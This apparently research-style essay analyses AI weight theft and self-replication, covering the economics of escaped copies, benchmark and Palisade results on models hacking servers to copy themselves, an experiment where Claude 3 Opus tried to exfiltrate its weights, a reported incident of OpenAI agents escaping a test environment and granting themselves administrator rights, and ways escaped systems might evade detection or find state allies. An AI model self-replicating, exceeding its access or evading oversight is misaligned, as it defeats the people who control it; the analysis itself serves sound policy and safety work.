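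Growth also slows as the copies compete for the same work or the same victims. A market worth $100 million a year, legal or criminal, could support at most 23,000 copies at the on-demand price, or 70,000 at the retail price. The system would need about $2.3 billion a year to rent as many chips as a developer that has 100,000. WannaCry's victims paid about $140,000 in total, enough to run 64 copies for six months. Other criminals have earned much more, so crime could plausibly support thousands of copies, but few lawful companies have the income needed to match a large developer.

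A system that hacks into other people's machines doesn't have to rent computers, so it is limited by how many suitable machines it can take over and keep.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, tests the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy running on it, and keeping that copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

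The models were best at the early steps, such as buying computing from a cloud company in a simplified test. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system has to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to. As of 26 October 2026, it had announced no newer self-replication scores on its blog.

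In a May 2026 test, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a set of weights and the agent software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
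| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Opus 4.6's result suggests that the weakness AISI found in copying is now much smaller, though Palisade didn't test whether a copy could keep its access for weeks. In a separate demonstration, the smallest model in the table started in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next server. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

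This is good evidence that models can do the copying, but not much evidence about the theft of a frontier model. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they couldn't reach their own, which were on their developers' servers. Qwen's weights are free to download, so no developer loses any lead when a Qwen model copies itself. The servers were also easy targets. Each had a single simple weakness, no defensive software and login details stored where a successful attacker could find them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding real servers that have suitable chips and are open to attack.

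Replicating a frontier model would be harder. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model runs on one older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A model like K2.6 needs four of the newest chips, and its file is five times the size of the larger Qwen model's. Far fewer machines can hold it, and their owners have more reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

A model that can't reach its own weights might try to recreate itself by training another model on its answers. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce and evolve, but considers reproduction through such training technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

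A model that could escape would not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Researchers have mostly seen this behaviour in situations they designed to provoke it. Many of the models in Palisade's test refused the task, including GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs.

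*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", the lowest grade on its scale. The rating is based on only two studies, which had conflicting results and covered no model newer than mid-2025. It is a judgement about the quality of the evidence, and Palisade's results would probably change it.

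### Whether an escaped system would stay small

One reason to expect an escaped model to stay small is Leike's prediction that it would fall behind. Another is that replication leaves traces a defender could look for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scans among them. Cloud companies can also check their customers' identities, and AISI's tests include these checks because a system would have to pass them.

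Each of these obstacles may fail. Companies that work with AI move large models between servers every day, so one more transfer may not stand out. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. At an hour per copy, a chain of copies could move 240 times in those 10 days if it found enough suitable machines. Defenders would have to disable every copy to stop the system. Blocking payment is also difficult, because many small companies rent machines with eight chips.

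A small population of escaped systems could still matter if it found allies. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, accepts that escaped systems would improve more slowly than those in the laboratories and so wouldn't take over the world, but suggests that one might look for human defectors or offer itself to China. A state that accepted would provide the chips that the system couldn't earn enough to buy. The commenter also worries that escaped systems could make it impossible to pause AI development, since only the developers who obeyed a pause would stop.

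Another commenter points out that a system doesn't have to move its weights to escape supervision. With stolen credentials, it could run extra copies on the developer's own servers and move only the agent software elsewhere. This would get around the limits on rent and hardware. If a system secretly used 1% of a developer's 100,000 chips, it could run 16,000 copies of a model like K2.6, which would otherwise cost it about $23 million a year. The developer could switch those copies off as soon as it found them.

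### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials and some private data. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts.

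The agents' actions inside OpenAI matter more for the question of stolen weights. They gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself new administrator rights. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, which is different from trying to escape.

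Nobody has publicly reported that any weights left OpenAI's control. *But have the weights left the server*, written before OpenAI published its report, argues that the absence of such reports isn't enough, and that a company whose AI escapes a test environment should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere. Several commenters thought a loss of weights unlikely. Developers normally run the model on one set of machines and let its agents execute code on another, so an agent that escapes the machines where it executes code still has to reach the ones that hold the weights. Developers also limit how much data can leave those machines.

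That separation is a good reason to doubt that weights got out. The evidence gives less support to one commenter's further argument that an agent moving through OpenAI's own systems would set off many more alarms. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using an unauthorized message system in late May, and a security alert on 27 June flagged related activity, but the evaluation continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack took place on 8 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

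During those twelve days OpenAI was paying for the chips the agents ran on, an advantage that an escaped system would not have. The company has since called the incident a "warning shot" and says it is isolating its test environments better and "further controlling access to model weights".

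## Rival states with large computing resources

A state that steals model weights can run them in its own data centres, so it doesn't face the shortage of chips that limits gangs and escaped AI systems. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. If those chips ran Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as B200s with the same total computing power, the site could run about 570,000 copies at 32 tokens per second, compared with 704 for the gang with $1 million a year. Huawei's chips are probably less efficient, but even a tenth of that number would be 57,000 copies.

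If China stole the best American model, the American lead in capability would fall to zero on the day China started running it. The United States would still have about seven times as much computing power. The main questions would then be how quickly the United States could use its extra computing power to regain the lead, and whether the stolen model would help China build the next one.

### Aschenbrenner's case that the lead would vanish

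Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case that theft erases the lead of legitimate developers. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. But he thought at the time that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them.

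He worried about a model that could do the work of AI researchers. Many copies of it could design a better model, which would do research faster and design an even better one, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If China stole such a model just as this process began, it could immediately start its own, even if it had been far behind. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote.

Some people reply that the United States would stay slightly ahead anyway by being faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner thinks this is too risky to rely on, because he expects China to find it much easier to build a 100-gigawatt cluster of chips and thinks China might take fewer precautions. He also thinks a theft would do great harm even if the United States stayed slightly ahead, because a lead of one or two years gives developers a reasonable margin to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of one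 or two months gives them none.

Aschenbrenner thought protecting know-how was even more urgent than protecting weights. He thought unpublished methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power and would put American companies years ahead if they stayed secret. In 2026, however, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. He estimated that better methods are worth about half an order of magnitude of computing power a year, so six months' progress is equivalent to having 1.8 times as much computing power. He could answer that the secrets leaked, as he predicted. Either way, the American lead in methods now looks smaller than the lead in chips.

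On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, made a similar argument in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing the weights of an advanced model, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked the companies for data on all known attempts to access their weights, and for details of their defences.

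### The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes in more detail what would happen after a theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as their best guess about the future and based its numbers on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows a leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

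In the story, China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the pace at which OpenBrain finds better methods, in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's login to take control of the servers and extract the encryption keys. They copy roughly 4% of a three-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic, and finish in less than two hours. A monitoring system detects an odd transfer, but too late.

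By August, DeepCent is running the stolen model and has trained it further, but it is working at only half of OpenBrain's pace. AI 2027 attributes this mainly to a shortage of chips, since OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. OpenBrain's newer models now speed up its research 25-fold, while DeepCent's models speed up its research tenfold.

The scenario puts China two months behind at this point. *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, puts it about six months behind before the theft (Dean, 2025). But a month of OpenBrain's research is worth far more in 2027 than in 2026.

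| | Mid-2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | 6 months | 2 months |
| OpenBrain's research speed-up over that period | about 1.5-fold | rising from 10-fold to 25-fold |
| Lag in months of research at the speed of humans working without AI | about 9 | between 20 and 50 |

China is therefore further behind after the theft when the gap is measured in research, although it would have been even further behind without the theft. These numbers are the authors' assumptions, so they don't show what a real theft would do. But even the authors, who take theft very seriously and expect AI to speed up research enormously, expect a shortage of chips to hold the thief back.

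Russia gains even less in the scenario. Its spies routinely steal American methods, but it has no major AI project that could use them. Similarly, East German industries gained more from espionage when their technology was already close to West Germany's.

### The computing lead that remains

The scenario's national shares are close to recent estimates. Epoch AI calculated from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of each year's supply rose from 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same research.

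| Comparison | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |
| All American companies and China (AI 2027) | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| OpenBrain and China (AI 2027) | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| OpenBrain with its American rivals' data centres, and China (AI 2027) | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The size of the lead depends on how much of a country's computing power goes to a single project. In the scenario, China puts nearly all its computing power into one project, while American companies compete with one another. The US government considers seizing the weaker companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's lead over China from 2:1 to 5:1. Real developers also control only part of their country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the top developers do not use much of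 the world's AI computing power. The United States as a whole could therefore have a 7:1 lead over China if it directed its companies' chips to a common purpose, but no single company could.

China's total computing capacity is very uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and estimated the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. The article presents this figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the work China's chips do, such as running chatbots, recommending videos and conducting surveillance, and reached almost the same figure.

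The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companion article's total depends on an assumption. The article estimates that the work requires about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then calculates China's total by assuming that only 20% of its chips are running at any moment. If the true share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30%, the total would be 1.9 million. If most of China's chips are idle, the state could run a stolen model on some of them without taking computing power from other uses, though some of the idle chips are still in transit or not yet installed.

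Smuggling probably doesn't change the ratio much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but says it would take millions of chips to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American cloud companies.

Aschenbrenner's fear that China could outbuild the United States is based largely on electricity and construction. Chips are currently the tighter limit, and without foreign ones China could be unable to fill its data centres even if it had all the electricity it wanted. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and a projected nine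 times in 2028. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

A computing lead eventually produces a capability lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers use about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese ones. This would put them about 13 months ahead if there were no distillation, but distillation cuts the lead to about 6.5 months.

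Suppose China stole the best American model today, and the stolen model did nothing to speed up its research. After three months American developers would have a model three months newer, while China would still be using the one it stole. After 6.5 months China's own developers would have caught up with the stolen model, and the lead would be back at its old length. If $L$ is the usual lead in months, the lead $t$ months after the theft is

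$$\min(t, L).$$

One theft would therefore reduce the developer's lead for about half a year. A thief that stole every new model could keep the lead near zero permanently, but would need to stay inside the developer's network for years.

### The stolen model as a research tool

That calculation fails if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much, which he thinks would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

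Suppose the speed-up is smaller, and an American developer's new model triples the pace of its research, as Agent-2 does. A Chinese rival's model speeds up research only 1.5-fold, and because the rival has fewer chips, it would get half as much done as the American developer with the same model. The rival starts six months of research behind, counting a month as what the American researchers could do in a month without AI. In a year, the American developer does 36 months of research.

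| What the rival steals | Research the rival does in a year | How far behind it is after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months' worth | 33 months |
| Weights | 18 months' worth | 24 months |
| Weights and methods | 18 months' worth | 18 months |

The stolen weights double the rival's pace and leave it nine months closer to the victim than it would be without them. Stealing the methods as well brings it another six months closer. So the weights are worth more as a research tool than the methods are as a starting point, at least after a year. But even in the last row, the gap grows from nothing to 18 months, because the victim has the same tool and more chips. A thief with the same tools as its victim can catch up only if something else lets it do research at least as fast.

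This could realistically happen. In this example, the American developer is twice as fast because it has more chips for research. If it switched half of those chips to serving customers while the Chinese rival used all of its chips for research, the two could work at the same pace. The developer might also stop for safety reasons, which is why Aschenbrenner cares so much about the length of the lead. If the American developer in the example paused its research, the rival would need eight months to catch up in methods without a theft, but only four with the stolen weights. If the rival had stolen the methods too, it would already have caught up. A theft can therefore make a safety pause too risky even if the developer is still ahead. In AI 2027, according to its summary, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it and has to decide whether to slow down while China is only a few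 months behind.

The table probably overstates how much a research tool helps a thief with few chips, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose a project takes the American developer ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for experiments. The Chinese rival has half as many chips for experiments, so they take eight weeks. Both then get a model that does the thinking and coding ten times faster.

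| | American developer | Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Project without the model | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Project with the model | 4.6 weeks | 8.6 weeks |
| Speed-up | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Greatest possible speed-up, if thinking and coding took no time | 2.5-fold | 1.75-fold |

The rival worked at 71% of the American developer's pace before either side had the model, but only 53% once both have it. As AI takes over the thinking, experiments take up a larger share of the remaining time, so having more chips matters more.

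AI 2027 describes a milder form of this limit. In its scenario, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model in March 2027, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This labour speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold. By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run the copies and 25% for experiments. A thief with few chips could therefore run the copies more easily than the experiments their research would require.

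A wiki page on the scenario *AI 2027* responds to critics who think a fixed supply of chips would keep research from speeding up much. The scenario's team expects AI to find many small ways to get more out of the same chips, with the gains building on one another. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with plenty of AI help but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers fit a modest speed-up better than a 25-fold one, and they were guessing about tools they hadn't used.

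Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is hypothetical and the scenario's multipliers are forecasts, so neither is evidence of how much a model stolen in 2026 would speed up research. The share of a developer's code that its models write doesn't measure the speed-up either. If coding takes 30% of researchers' time and a model does 80% of the coding instantly, their work overall is only $1/(1 - 0.3 \times 0.8)$, or 1.3, times as fast. Measuring the speed-up would require comparing how quickly similar teams make progress with and without the model, using the same number of chips.

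### What export rules protect

The US government briefly used export controls to protect weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about ten times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rule exempted open-weight models and made exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

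Thieves would not have applied for a licence, but the rule could still have made theft harder by limiting the number of foreign data centres that held copies of the weights. It never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it, arguing that the rule would hold back American companies and damage relations with other countries.

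The export rules that followed in 2026 concerned chips, and one issued in January made it easier for China to buy them. It lets officials approve sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, case by case (Institute for Progress, 2026). Institute for Progress estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese developers about four times as much new computing power as China could manufacture that year. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a larger case, in which three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

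An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so each exported H200 adds one H100-equivalent to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million. The table holds the American total constant.

| H200s exported to China | American lead over China | Lead of one American company that now has twice China's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 million | 5.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 million | 3.5 to 1 | about equal |

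In the last row's scenario, the company would have no lead of either kind if China had also stolen its best model. Chip exports and theft are more dangerous together than apart, because theft supplies the model and exports supply the chips to run it on a large scale.

Exports so far may have been smaller than the rule allows. TIME reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, though a researcher it interviewed still expected the rule to boost China's AI capabilities significantly. Since 31 May 2026, the United States has also required companies with Chinese owners to get a licence to buy these chips, wherever the companies are based, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing.

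Congress has meanwhile begun to examine distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends penalising illicit extraction, sharing information about threats and strengthening defences.
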